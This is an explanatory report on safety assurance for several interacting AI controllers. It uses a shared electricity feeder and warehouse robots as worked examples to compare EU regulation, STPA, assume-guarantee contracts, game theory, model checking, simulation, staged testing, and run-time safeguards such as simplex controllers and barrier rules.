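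Faulkner and Nicholson (2023), in *Challenges in Safety Mitigation and Assurance of Multi-agent Complex Systems*, look at what changes when software agents take over roles from human users. They ask how engineers can show that one agent with an active role is safe enough, and then what happens when several agents interact. They pay particular attention to single-point failures, in which losing one part disables the whole, and to common-cause failures. They also connect approval to the system's architecture, meaning how its parts are arranged. The same three systems could be safe on separate lines and unsafe on one feeder, so an approval that ignores the arrangement would miss the difference.

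### What aviation, rail and process plants already do

Engineers could reply that they have assured combinations of systems for decades. Airliners from different manufacturers carry collision-avoidance equipment that exchanges signals, so that one aircraft climbs when the other descends. Railway interlockings prevent signallers from setting conflicting routes. Staff at chemical plants study how a change in one vessel would affect the rest of the process, and they must formally review modifications before making them.

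This reply is largely right. *The Safety of Autonomy* also concludes that established safety principles, such as the need to find and remove single points of failure, still apply to autonomous systems, although engineers have to supplement or revise their methods.

These industries can still have interaction failures. In 2002, two aircraft approached each other over Überlingen in Germany. The collision-avoidance equipment told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but an air traffic controller told the first crew to descend. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people. The equipment on both aircraft had worked correctly, but there was no clear international rule about whether to follow the equipment or the controller when they disagreed.

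The older methods work largely because engineers know how each part will behave and control changes to it. Collision-avoidance equipment follows published logic, so engineers can simulate millions of encounters between aircraft. They couldn't rely on such simulations if each airline's equipment had learned its own tactics and kept adjusting them.

A plant can recover much of this control by freezing its models, testing them together and treating every update as a modification that needs approval. The rules for xApps on mobile networks already prevent a learned xApp from changing after installation. However, a frozen model can't adapt when the plant changes. Freezing is also less effective for a language-model agent that keeps a memory, because its behaviour can change with its notes even if the model stays the same.

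Al-Refai and colleagues propose graded certification for agents, like that used in aviation and the car industry. This would concentrate effort where failures do the most harm. But if assessors graded each agent alone, two agents with the highest grade could still have incompatible assumptions about each other.

Divided ownership is a separate difficulty, and it would exist even if all the controllers followed fixed rules instead of learning. An airport or a chemical plant usually has an organisation with the power to refuse a change, but the feeder's three owners can't refuse one another's changes.

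### What current rules say about interactions

The European Union's AI Act sets the most detailed binding rules for high-risk AI systems, but the main duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amending regulation enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation starts to apply |
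| 2 December 2027 | Duties start for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties start for high-risk AI in regulated products, and separate AI requirements start for machinery |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk AI systems intended for public authorities must comply, even if they are older |

The AI Act doesn't require anyone to approve a group of separately supplied systems. Its duties on interaction each concern one provider and one product. Providers must make high-risk systems as resilient as possible to errors that arise when they interact with people or other systems. Their technical documentation must describe how the system interacts with outside hardware and software, including other AI systems. After sale, they must monitor the system's performance and, where relevant, analyse its interaction with other AI systems. A provider that took these duties seriously would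 test its product alongside the systems it is likely to interact with.

Many systems in infrastructure will also fall outside the high-risk category. The category covers "safety components" used in managing and operating road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act's *Recital 55* describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property. The European Commission gives the example of an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's commentary on the Commission's draft guidelines, calls the category narrow because a system must meet several conditions at once.

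The 2026 amendment clarified that an AI system used only to optimise performance, improve efficiency or automate a task isn't a safety component unless its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. The three systems on the feeder probably wouldn't qualify, because they belong to customers and are meant to save or earn money.

On a plain reading, the words "failure or malfunctioning" in the definition also don't fit interaction failures well, because each system may be working as intended. A regulator who asks what would happen if the depot's charger broke down might find no danger, since the vans would stay uncharged. The danger comes from the charger, the battery and the factory all working normally at the same time. Courts or the Commission could interpret the words more broadly.

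The rules on sharing information apply along the supply chain. A company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. If another company turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must share documentation, known limitations and access for testing, unless it has ruled out such a use. These duties would help a company that builds several models into one product. But the suppliers of the battery and the charger don't supply each other, so neither would have to share anything with the other.

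A high-risk system already on the market before its duties take effect is exempt from them unless its own design later changes significantly. Further units of the same model can also remain exempt. Adding other systems around an exempt system doesn't change its design, so a controller installed in 2027 could be working alongside ten new adaptive systems by 2035 and still be exempt. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2030.

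Machinery rules come closer to regulating the combination. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), machines that work together as an integral whole count as one machine. Whoever assembles them takes on the manufacturer's duties and has to assess the risks of the whole. The regulation also requires manufacturers to consider how a self-changing machine could develop, and to ensure that connecting another device doesn't create a hazard. A robot arm and the press it loads on the same production line would count as an integral whole, but two separately controlled fleets of robots that share a warehouse floor might not, even though they can block each other.

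The 2026 amendment moved machinery out of the AI Act's main regime. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that manufacturers should in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The Commission has to add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. It could use them to address interactions between systems explicitly, but the amendment doesn't require it to.

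Technical standards leave much to the engineer who decides where a system's boundary lies. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety (the part of safety that depends on control and protection equipment working correctly), requires a hazard analysis of the equipment and its controls. If the engineer treats a whole production line as one system, the analysis has to include the ways its controllers affect each other, but if each machine is a separate system, it may not have to. The 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at all but the lowest of its four safety levels. The newer ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) discusses AI and functional safety, but as a technical report it sets no requirements.

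Another standard, ISO 21448, fits interaction failures better because it covers hazards that arise when no component is broken, such as those caused by a gap in the specification. Al-Refai and colleagues explain that developers have to define the conditions in which a vehicle can operate, detect when it leaves them and make it fall back to safe behaviour. A car manufacturer could include other driverless cars in those conditions, but it would need to know how those cars behave.

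Government guidance is broader but not binding. CISA and its partners tell infrastructure operators to demand that vendors be open about the AI in their products, and to keep people responsible for safety. This helps an operator choose equipment for its own plant but gives it no right to information about a neighbour's equipment. Gradient Institute's advice for language-model agents with several owners covers neighbours too, but neighbours are free to ignore it.

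### Who is responsible for the combination?

Responsibility for the whole is clearest where one organisation can inspect the parts and refuse changes.

| Combination | Who answers for the whole | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Robots in one company's warehouse | The company | Flaws that its own tests miss |
| Machines from several suppliers on one production line | Whoever assembles the line | Later updates that the assembler doesn't know about |
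| xApps on a mobile network | The network operator, which chooses what to install | Behaviour that suppliers keep secret |
| Depot, battery and factory on one feeder | The network company, for the line's capacity and voltage | How the customers' systems adapt to each other |
| Driverless taxis from several companies | Nobody (each company answers for its own cars) | Blockages that involve more than one fleet |
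| Plants in different industries that use the same AI model | Nobody (each plant answers for its own use) | Joint failures across the plants |

If the feeder overloads, customers will expect the network company to restore their supply and prevent another overload, and the company can lower their limits. But it has no general duty to find out how the battery's software responds to the depot's, and its meters may be too slow to show an oscillation.

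The gap is wider for plants that share a model. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. But a developer may not know that a water company and a railway have both built its model into their controls, and neither operator has a reason to tell the other. Sifakis separates the question of who can be held accountable for an agent's actions from whether the agent behaves well. In this case, the question of accountability would have no answer even if everyone behaved well.

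Authorities can close some of these gaps by setting conditions for connecting to shared infrastructure. Grid operators are already doing this with data centres. PJM didn't own the backup equipment that disconnected in Virginia, but it can propose rules for customers who want to use its grid. A network company could require the feeder's three customers to declare how quickly their systems respond to voltage and price, and to give notice before an update changes this. It would need staff who could check the declarations, and owners would object to the delay. But the owners wouldn't have to reveal their models, because the network company only needs to know how each system behaves on the line.

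## Which methods can find dangerous interactions before deployment?

Engineers can analyse a group of systems in several ways before deployment. These methods need different information and give different kinds of assurance, which are easiest to compare on a single example.

Suppose the feeder can carry 10 megawatts (MW), and the homes and shops on it use 4 MW, the base load. The depot, the battery and the factory each have an AI system that may add up to 3 MW of load. Each supplier tests its own system with the other two switched off, and the system passes because the load reaches only 7 MW. Tests of every pair would pass too, because any two systems together bring the load to exactly 10 MW, but all three together bring it to 13 MW, which is over the feeder's limit.

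Anyone who has all the numbers can find this overload by adding them up. The methods become useful when the numbers are split among several owners, or when each system's demand depends on what the others do.

### Mapping who controls what

Nancy Leveson's system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for ways control can be inadequate. *RL-STPA* (2026) contrasts this with treating an accident as a chain of broken components. The difference matters for interaction failures because a loss can occur while every component in a control loop works properly, as *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out.

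*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) divides the work into four stages. On the feeder, they would look like this:

1. Name the losses to avoid and the hazards that could cause them. The loss is that customers have no power, and the hazard is a load above 10 MW.
2. Draw the control structure, which includes every controller, what it controls and what information it gets back. Each AI system controls its own demand and receives the price and its own meter reading. The network company sets the connection limits and measures the total load.
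3. Work out how each control action could become unsafe.
4. Work out why a controller might take each unsafe action.

The drawing in stage 2 already shows a weakness. The network company receives data on the total load, but the three systems that decide when to draw power do not.

Stage 3 uses four types of unsafe control action.

| Type | Example on the feeder |
|---|---|
| A necessary action doesn't happen | The network company doesn't order a reduction when the load passes 10 MW |
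| An action happens when it is dangerous | The depot starts to draw 3 MW while the battery and the factory are each drawing 3 MW |
| An action happens too early, too late or in the wrong order | The factory starts its furnaces two minutes before the battery stops charging, while the depot is also charging |
| An action stops too soon or lasts too long | The depot keeps charging after its scheduled hour, when the other two have started |

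In the second row, the depot's system might act because it has no figure for the total load, or because all three systems received the same low price at the same time. The analyst turns these causes into a requirement, such as "a system may start only if the total load will stay within 10 MW". None of the three systems can meet this requirement yet, so the network company would have to send them the total load or divide up the capacity in advance.

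STPA needs only a description of who controls what, so engineers can use it before anyone has written the software. It also covers different kinds of controllers, including people and language-model agents. When a system combines the two, errors of timing and duration deserve particular attention because an AI system can act much faster than the person supervising it.

Engineers can also apply the method to equipment already in service. In Virginia in July 2024, about 1,260 MW of data centre demand left the grid at the third voltage dip. The control action, switching to backup power, was unsafe when many sites took it during the same fault, and it lasted too long because somebody had to reconnect each site by hand. An analyst could have found both problems without estimating how often lightning protection fails. But they are easier to see in hindsight, because finding them beforehand would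 have required putting one company's power line and other companies' backup equipment on the same diagram.

The method doesn't guarantee that the analyst finds every hazard, and it gives no probabilities. Because it considers the worst case, a long list of unsafe actions may include some that would almost never happen. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes it as labour-intensive and dependent on experts. With three systems that can each start or stop, the four types of unsafe action give 24 questions. Twenty systems give 160, and if the answer to each depends on which of the other 19 are running, there are about 84 million cases. The analyst then has to group similar systems and may overlook a dangerous combination.

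Learned controllers make stage 4 harder because engineers have to infer from tests why the controller acted unsafely. With a conventional controller, they can trace the unsafe action to a written rule.

### Dividing the limit into contracts

An assume-guarantee contract states what one system guarantees and what it assumes about the others. The earlier safety cases for the battery and the depot were circular, because each system's good behaviour was guaranteed only if the other behaved well. A fixed cap avoids this problem because each system can keep to it whatever its neighbours do.

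Suppose each AI system guarantees that it will never draw more than 2 MW, and the network company guarantees that the base load will stay at or below 4 MW. The highest possible load is then

4 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 10 MW

This proof holds at every price and for every version of the software that stays within the cap. The network company doesn't need to know how the battery's model makes decisions, and the supplier can retrain it without repeating the analysis.

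The drawback is idle capacity. If only the depot needs power, the load is 6 MW and 4 MW goes unused. The depot still gets 2 MW instead of 3, so its vans take 50% longer to charge.

If a faulty update makes the battery draw 3 MW, the load reaches 11 MW when the other two systems are at their caps. The depot and the factory then lose power even though they stayed within their caps. On a night when the depot and the factory each draw only 1 MW, the load is 9 MW and nobody notices the breach, so it could continue for months. A cold evening that raised the base load to 5 MW would also cause an overload, even with all three systems within their caps.

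Lower caps can allow for one breach. If each system were capped at 1.5 MW, one could draw its full 3 MW and the load would still be within the line's limit, at 4 + 3 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 10 MW. But at least 1.5 MW would always be idle when all the systems complied, and two breaches at once would still overload the line.

The owners could recover some capacity with a conditional contract. For example, the depot may draw 3 MW while the battery is committed to staying at or below 1 MW. The total is still 10 MW, but safety now depends on the depot receiving a message when that commitment ends. If the battery returns to 2 MW before the message arrives, the load rises to 11 MW.

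The rules that keep data centres connected to the grid are contracts of this kind. Dominion's rule requires customers to tolerate at least six reconnection attempts. Customers who met it should have stayed connected through all six dips in July 2024, but the rule doesn't cover a seventh.

A contract also covers only the quantities it mentions. The caps on the feeder limit how much power each system draws but not how strongly it reacts to voltage. Two systems could stay below 2 MW and still drive the voltage up and down unless the contract also limited their combined gain.

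### What each owner gains

Contracts set out what the systems should do, but a system's owner may profit from breaking one. Analysts can use game theory to work out what each party would choose if it considered only its own gain.

Suppose electricity costs 50 euros per megawatt-hour for one hour tonight and 150 euros afterwards. A system that draws 3 MW in the cheap hour saves 300 euros. Suppose also that an overload wears out the network company's cable but doesn't interrupt anyone's supply that night, so the three owners pay nothing for it.

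A system's best response is the choice with the highest payoff, given what the others do. Here it is always to draw power, because doing so saves 300 euros however many others do the same. When all three draw power, none can gain by changing only its own choice, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It puts a load of 13 MW on the feeder. An equilibrium can therefore be harmful, so *Investigation on Demand Side Management Techniques in the Smart Grid* (2014) advises checking that it benefits the players and society, for example by lowering peak demand.

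The network company could charge each active system 450 euros if the load exceeds 10 MW.

| Other systems drawing power | Gain from drawing power without the charge | Gain with the charge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 euros | 300 euros |
| One | 300 euros | 300 euros |
| Two | 300 euros | −150 euros |

With this charge, the load stays at 10 MW in an equilibrium where two systems draw power and one waits. But there are three such equilibria, one for each system that could wait, and the charge doesn't determine which will occur.

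If the systems can't agree on who waits, each might decide at random. Let p be the probability that a system draws power. In equilibrium, drawing power has to be worth as much as waiting, because otherwise every system would simply take the better option. The other two both draw power with probability p², so

300 − 450p² = 0

which gives p ≈ 0.82. All three then draw power with probability p³, or about 54%. The charge was meant to prevent overloads, but in this equilibrium the line is overloaded more than half the time. Reducing the probability to 1% would take a charge of about 6,500 euros. The systems would then be so cautious that they used an average of only 1.9 of the 6 MW available to them.

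A priority rule works better here. If the depot goes first, the battery second and the factory third, and each may start only if enough capacity remains, the factory waits and the load is 10 MW. No system has to predict what the others will do, and the owners can rotate the order each night, but the network company needs a way to enforce the rule.

Self-interest doesn't always cause a problem. *Efficient Energy Distribution in a Smart Grid using Multi-Player Games* (2016) calculates the least energy that a group of houses with shared solar power would need if they all cooperated. The paper then looks for strategies that keep each house's own costs low, and total energy use stays at that minimum.

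All of these predictions assume that the systems reach an equilibrium. Suppose instead that, with the charge of 450 euros, each system expects the others to repeat what they did the night before. After a night when none of them drew power, each expects spare capacity, so all three draw power and the load is 13 MW. The next night, each expects the other two to draw power, so all three wait and the load is 4 MW. The line is then overloaded every second night, although each system responds sensibly to what it observed. If just one system changed its choice each night, they would settle with two drawing power and one waiting.

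Learning systems may keep changing for other reasons, such as retraining or a new forecast. An analysis of a single night can also miss strategies whose benefits appear only over time, such as punishing rivals, as some of the simulated generators learned to do.

To use game theory, the analyst has to know each system's choices and the payoff it gets from each one. A supplier may keep the payoffs secret, and a learned system may not pursue its owner's profit exactly. If the payoffs are right, the analysis proves which outcomes are stable, but not that the systems will reach them.

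### Checking every sequence of events

The game above lasts one hour. On a real feeder, each decision affects the next, because a depot that waits at one o'clock has more vans to charge at two. Model checking can prove statements about every sequence of events that a model allows. The analyst specifies the system's possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads to another state. In a stochastic game, several players choose the actions, and the next state is drawn at random from the resulting probabilities.

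A model checker can then calculate what one player, or a group of players, can guarantee against any behaviour by the others. On the feeder, it would give these results:

- The battery can keep the load within 10 MW on its own, by waiting. The other two can then add at most 6 MW to the base load.
- The battery can't be sure of charging at 3 MW without an overload, because the other two may both start.
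- The battery and the depot together can keep the load within the limit and still charge, if they take turns. The factory can't cause an overload by itself.

In practice, questions usually include probabilities, such as whether the load has at least a 99.9% chance of staying within the limit for the next 24 hours. If the answer is no, the tool can often produce a strategy that causes the failure, which gives engineers something specific to fix.

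The difficulty is the number of states. Suppose the model has 4 power levels and 10 levels of remaining work for each AI system, which gives each system 40 states. Three systems then have 40³ = 64,000 combinations. Adding five price levels and ten levels of base load raises this to 3.2 million, and adding a fourth AI system raises it to 128 million. With only three systems, but with each storing the last five prices, there are 2 billion states.

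*Microgrid Demand Side Management*, a case study for the PRISM-games model checker, applied the method to household electricity use. At each time step, a manager contacts one household at random, and that household may have a task to run, such as a load of washing. Each task's cost per step equals the number of tasks running, so the total cost rises with the square of that number. Households follow a rule that Hildmann and Saffre proposed in 2011. If the cost is below an agreed limit, a household starts its task at once. Otherwise it starts the task with a set probability, which is 80% in the published three-household model.

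Earlier simulations, which assumed that every household followed the rule, had found that it greatly reduced peak demand and cost. The model checker covered three days of 16 steps each and allowed some households to ignore the limit. A single household or small group that ignored it could guarantee itself a better result per household than any larger group working together. The rule therefore rewarded the households that broke it, a flaw the simulations had missed.

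The repair lets the manager cancel one task per step when the cost is above the limit. Full cooperation then becomes the best option, and small groups can no longer guarantee a gain by cheating. They may still gain in practice, because the calculation assumes the worst case for the cheater, in which the manager may cancel the cheater's own task. A manager that cancelled tasks at random would probably deter cheating less. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2015) describes another way to repair the same scheme, by restricting a selfish household only where necessary.

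| Households | States in the model | Time to check one property (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,302 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 33,528 | 3 |
| 4 | 178,272 | 17 |
| 5 | 743,904 | 70 |
| 6 | 2,384,369 | 232 |
| 7 | 6,241,312 | 750 |

Going from two households to seven multiplied the number of states by almost 1,200. The researchers couldn't analyse more than seven households, although most streets have more.

### Larger models and learned controllers

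Newer tools can handle more states, but progress depends heavily on the kind of question. *ATL\*AS* (2025) compares two ways of storing a model. A tool that listed every state took over 27 hours to check nearly 500,000 states, while a symbolic tool, which uses formulas to represent many states at once, checked more than 3 million in under an hour and a half. However, the model was a simple counter, and an irregular power network may not compress as well.

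*Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) presents a method that accepts a range for each probability and assumes the worst value in it. Earlier tools unrealistically required the analyst to know every probability exactly. When two players had directly opposed goals, the method handled more than 2 million states within two hours. When each player had its own goal and the method had to find an equilibrium, the limit was about 400,000 states.

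Allowing for uncertainty in the probabilities can make a check much slower. In one case study with two robots and 20,450 states, the check took about 9 seconds with exact probabilities and 48 minutes when they could be off by 0.01. The combined score that the robots could achieve fell from 0.49 to 0.40, so a small error in the model can noticeably change the result. He and Parker also found that the number of actions available to each player affects the running time more than the number of states does, which is a problem for AI systems that can choose among many power levels. Their tool also accepts only two players, so an analyst would have to combine two of the feeder's three systems into one player.

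Checking several agents together remains hard even with better software. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for checking language-model agents, the problem is PSPACE-complete in the size of the separate agents, so no fast general method is known. The two multi-agent studies in the survey avoided the problem by reducing the agents to a single thread of actions. Such a model could miss a race condition like the one between Amazon's two Enactors, which depended on both programs acting at once. If each system remembers everything but observes only its own readings, no algorithm can answer every question about what several of them can achieve together.

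Learned controllers need another step, because a neural network is usually too complex to check directly. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) trained a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no tests, to imitate each network in a group of simulated drones. The trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time. The researchers then checked the drones in pairs and added up the pairs' collision probabilities to get an upper limit on the group's collision probability.

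Seven drones form 21 pairs, and the upper limit on the probability of a collision was 0.41%, close to the 0.38% measured in simulation and below the target of 1%. Ten drones form 45 pairs. If each pair has a collision probability of about 0.03%, the limit rises to 1.35% and the proof fails, even if the drones are safe.

The result for seven drones is also less certain than Farooq and Iqbal suggest. They estimate that the error could be as much as 0.08 percentage points for each pair, or 1.68 points for all 21. That error alone would exceed 1%, yet they write that the total remains well below 1%. The simulations do support a total well below 1%, so the drones may well be safe, but the calculation doesn't guarantee it.

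Checking systems in pairs makes sense for collisions because a collision involves two drones. It would miss the feeder overload because every pair stays within 10 MW.

The number of states is much less of a problem if the agents don't affect each other's behaviour. *Correct-by-Design Control Synthesis of Stochastic Multi-agent Systems* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes controllers designed for 20 agents with 100 states each. A table of every combination would need about 2.4 × 10⁴¹ bytes of memory, while the paper's method needed less than 8 megabytes per step. The method also gives a proven minimum probability that the whole group meets its goal. But each agent has to move independently, and the paper leaves goals that require interaction to future work. The method could suit three systems that keep to fixed caps. It wouldn't apply if the battery raised the voltage and the depot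 reacted, which is the kind of coupling an analyst most needs to check.

### Simulation and the search for rare failures

When a model has too many states to check them all, engineers can simulate some of its possible histories. In an agent-based simulation, each system runs its own software or rules and responds to the others step by step. The quality of the resulting estimate depends on the number of runs and on how well the simulator represents the real systems.

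A few test runs can miss a failure. In the ring-road experiment, traffic jammed in 3 of 10 runs with four model-driven cars. If the true rate is 30%, a tester who does three runs has about a one in three chance (0.7³) of seeing no jam.

Rarer failures need a steered search. Suppose the load reaches 7 MW on one simulated night in 100, rises from there to 10 MW in one case in 100, and then to 13 MW in one case in 100. The overload happens on one night in a million, so ordinary simulation would need about 100 million nights to produce 100 examples. A technique called splitting needs far fewer:

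1. Simulate 10,000 nights. About 100 of them reach 7 MW. Save the state of the simulation at that moment.
2. Restart each saved state 100 times with different random events. About 100 of these 10,000 runs reach 10 MW. Save them too.
3. Restart those 100 times each. About 100 runs reach 13 MW.

This takes 30,000 runs, many of them shorter than a full night. Multiplying the three fractions gives the overload's true probability, 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100. The engineers must be able to save everything that affects a system's behaviour, including the memory of a language-model agent. They also need a good measure of how close the system is to failure. Total load is an obvious measure for this feeder, but a search guided by load may never find an oscillation, if that is the real danger.

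Importance sampling makes a dangerous condition more common in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose the price is very low on one night in 1,000, and the engineers simulate that price on half of the nights. Each overload on a low-price night counts as 1/500 of an overload. If they find 50 such overloads in 10,000 simulated nights, the corrected total is 0.1, or one overload per 100,000 nights.

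Engineers can also have an optimiser search for the weather, prices and faults that bring the load closest to 10 MW. This may find a failure quickly, but it doesn't show how likely the failure is.

None of these techniques corrects a wrong model of the other agents. Suppose the simulator has each of the three systems start on 10% of low-price nights, independently of the others, so that all three start together on one such night in 1,000. If two of the systems use the same forecasting model and always start together, the true figure is one in 100, and if all three do, it is one in 10. More simulation runs would make the estimate of one in 1,000 more precise but would not bring it closer to the true figure.

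Neighbouring systems change their behaviour in response to the system under test, but simulators often leave this out. The predictions from xApp profiles in mobile networks left it out too.

### Testing in stages

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a study from Gradient Institute, call simulation the workhorse of testing before deployment but don't think it is enough. They recommend four stages, in which a failure can do more damage at each stage than at the one before. Their advice is for language-model agents, but the same stages would suit the feeder:

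1. Simulation and probing. The engineers run copies of the three systems on a simplified line and try low prices, late meter readings and a system that ignores its cap.
2. Sandboxed testing. They connect the real software to a realistic simulation of the feeder, with no link to the actual equipment.
3. A pilot. The three systems run on the real line but may draw only 1 MW each. The load can't exceed 7 MW, but the engineers can see whether the systems start together.
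4. Full deployment with monitoring. The systems get their normal limits, and the engineers watch for known failures and leave ways to discover new ones.

Each stage tests the conclusions of the one before. Suppose the simulation predicted that all three systems would start together on 1% of nights, but they did so on 8 nights of a 30-night pilot. The simulator's model of the systems is almost certainly wrong, and the engineers should find out why before they raise the limits. A pilot without any such nights would be much weaker evidence, because if the true rate is 1%, there is a 74% chance that 30 nights will pass without one.

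Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate from a simulation by a safety factor, with a larger factor for less trustworthy simulations. On the feeder, a factor of 10 would be enough if two systems share a forecasting model, but not if all three do. A safety factor also gives no protection if the simulation found no failures, because multiplying zero still gives zero. For rare failures, Reid and colleagues recommend stress tests rather than many repetitions of normal conditions. Engineers could cut off a communication channel, give two agents contradictory goals or insert a malfunctioning agent.

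Engineers should also test the same agents they will deploy. A new tool or a reworded prompt can change the group's behaviour so much that engineers are in effect testing a different agent. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest rewording the prompts without changing their meaning, to check whether the group behaves the same way.

A pilot can be misleading because people usually watch it closely. If an engineer steps in whenever two systems start to conflict, the conflict may become serious only after the engineer has left. The 1 MW limit on the feeder could also hide conflicts, since systems that expect too little power in the cheap hour may choose other hours.

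The study covers only agents that a single organisation configures and deploys. The three owners on the feeder would have to agree to a joint pilot, and any later software update could make the pilot's results out of date. The network company could require a pilot as a condition of connection, but it would also need the right to require another after an update.

### Comparing the methods

STPA is a sensible place to start because it needs the least information and can reveal which quantities the other methods should include. If owners can accept some idle capacity, a fixed cap is the easiest way to get a proof. Model checking is more useful for a small set of rules that many sites will use, such as the household scheme, where one flaw would affect every site. An analysis based only on a diagram or a model can't find a coupling that the analyst left out, such as a forecasting model that two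 suppliers both use. Tests that run the real systems together can reveal such a coupling if they last long enough for it to have a visible effect.

| Method | What it needs | What it provides | Main limit | Result on the feeder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | A map of controllers, actions and information | A list of unsafe actions and requirements | May be incomplete, and gives no probabilities | No system receives the total load |
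| Contracts | A limit that each party can keep | Proof for the whole, if everyone complies | Idle capacity, and no protection from an unplanned breach | Caps of 2 MW keep the load at or below 10 MW |
| Game theory | Each party's choices and payoffs | The outcomes that would be stable | The systems may never settle | All three draw power unless a charge or a priority rule changes the outcome |
| Model checking | States, actions and probabilities | Proof about every sequence in the model | The number of states grows too fast | Any one system can prevent an overload by waiting |
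| Simulation and rare-failure search | Software or models of all the systems | Examples of failures, and often an estimate of their frequency | A wrong model of the neighbours gives a wrong estimate | An overload one night in a million takes 30,000 runs to study instead of 100 million |
| Staged testing | Access to the real systems and permission to test them together | Evidence that each stage can confirm or contradict | Short pilots miss rare failures | A pilot at 1 MW each shows whether the systems start together |

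## Which safeguards can contain a dangerous interaction in operation?

Proofs and tests before deployment can miss a dangerous interaction. Run-time safeguards limit or override systems while they operate, so they can help even if nobody foresaw the cause of the danger. But engineers developed many of them for a single machine, and a safeguard that works for one robot can fail when the robot next to it uses the same safeguard.

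### A simple controller in reserve

The simplex arrangement pairs a complex controller that engineers can't verify with a simple one that they can. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) describe its three parts in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. A high-performance controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the machine. A safe controller may do no more than stop it, and a safety monitor selects which of the two is in control.

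The monitor has to switch to the safe controller before anything goes wrong, while that controller can still prevent an accident. Suppose a warehouse robot moves at 2 metres per second (m/s), brakes at 1 m/s², and takes 0.25 seconds to react. It covers 0.5 metres before braking and 2 metres while braking (2² / (2 × 1)), so the monitor has to take over at least 2.5 metres from an obstacle. If it takes over at 2.4 metres, the robot can't stop in time.

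Engineers often can't prove exactly which situations the safe controller can recover from, so they use a cautious estimate. The monitor then interrupts the better controller more often than necessary. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce these unnecessary interruptions by keeping several safe controllers and choosing the one that suits the situation.

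*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safe controller doesn't have to do the same job as the one it replaces. A rule that can only stop a robot is a valid backup for a network that sorts parcels. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that copies remain vulnerable to the same design faults, so the rule may also be a better backup than a second copy of the network. A short braking rule shares few flaws with a neural network, but both will fail if they depend on the same broken sensor.

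Nesti and colleagues tested the arrangement on a balancing pendulum and a small rover, and the backup prevented failures caused by the learned controller. They also warn that switching between two controllers can itself cause instability. If the monitor takes over at 2.5 metres and hands back control at 2.6, the robot may lurch as control passes back and forth. Handing back control only at 3.5 metres would make this less likely.

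A larger gap is needed if the obstacle is another robot with the same safeguard. When two robots approach each other, each moving at 2 m/s, each needs 2.5 metres to stop, so together they need 5. If each monitor treats the other robot as a fixed obstacle and brakes only when the gap is 2.5 metres, the robots will collide.

### A barrier rule for two robots

A shield leaves the learned agent in charge but blocks or changes its unsafe actions. When a language model controls equipment, filtering its text isn't enough. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an instruction with no harmful wording can still cause a dangerous movement, so it recommends safeguards that check commands against physical limits.

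One common kind of shield uses a barrier rule, which limits how fast a safety margin may shrink. Suppose two warehouse robots must stay at least 1 metre apart. If d is the distance between them in metres, the spare distance is d − 1, and the rule might be

closing speed ≤ 0.5 per second × (d − 1)

When the robots are 3 metres apart, the spare distance is 2 metres and they may approach each other at up to 1 m/s. At 2 metres the limit is 0.5 m/s, and at 1 metre it is zero. The robots slow down gradually, without the sudden braking that helped turn small differences into traffic jams on the simulated ring road.

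If each robot treats the other as stationary, each may drive at 1 m/s, and the gap closes at 2 m/s. Robots that could measure and change their speed instantly would still never use up the spare distance, but real robots need time to react and brake. A robot moving at 1 m/s that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 0.5 m/s² travels 1.5 metres before it stops. If only one robot is moving, the remaining gap is 1.5 metres, but if both are moving, they collide.

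Splitting the allowance between the two robots solves this. Each may drive at 0.5 m/s, so the gap closes at no more than 1 m/s. If both have to stop, each travels half a metre and 2 metres still separate them. However, a robot approaching a parked one is also limited to 0.5 m/s, although 1 m/s would be safe.

### Deadlock

Splitting the allowance can also cause a deadlock. If the two robots meet head-on in a narrow aisle, they slow down as they approach and stop about 1 metre apart. Neither is allowed to go forward, and nothing makes either one back up. The deadlock still satisfies the barrier rule because the robots are a safe distance apart.

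The simplest way to break a deadlock is to give one robot priority and make the other reverse, but a robot with low priority may then wait a very long time in a busy warehouse. Each robot could instead decide at random whether to reverse. If each does so with probability one half, exactly one reverses in half of all attempts, so breaking the deadlock takes two attempts on average. Neither method works if other robots have queued up behind both, so it is better to prevent the deadlock than to break it.

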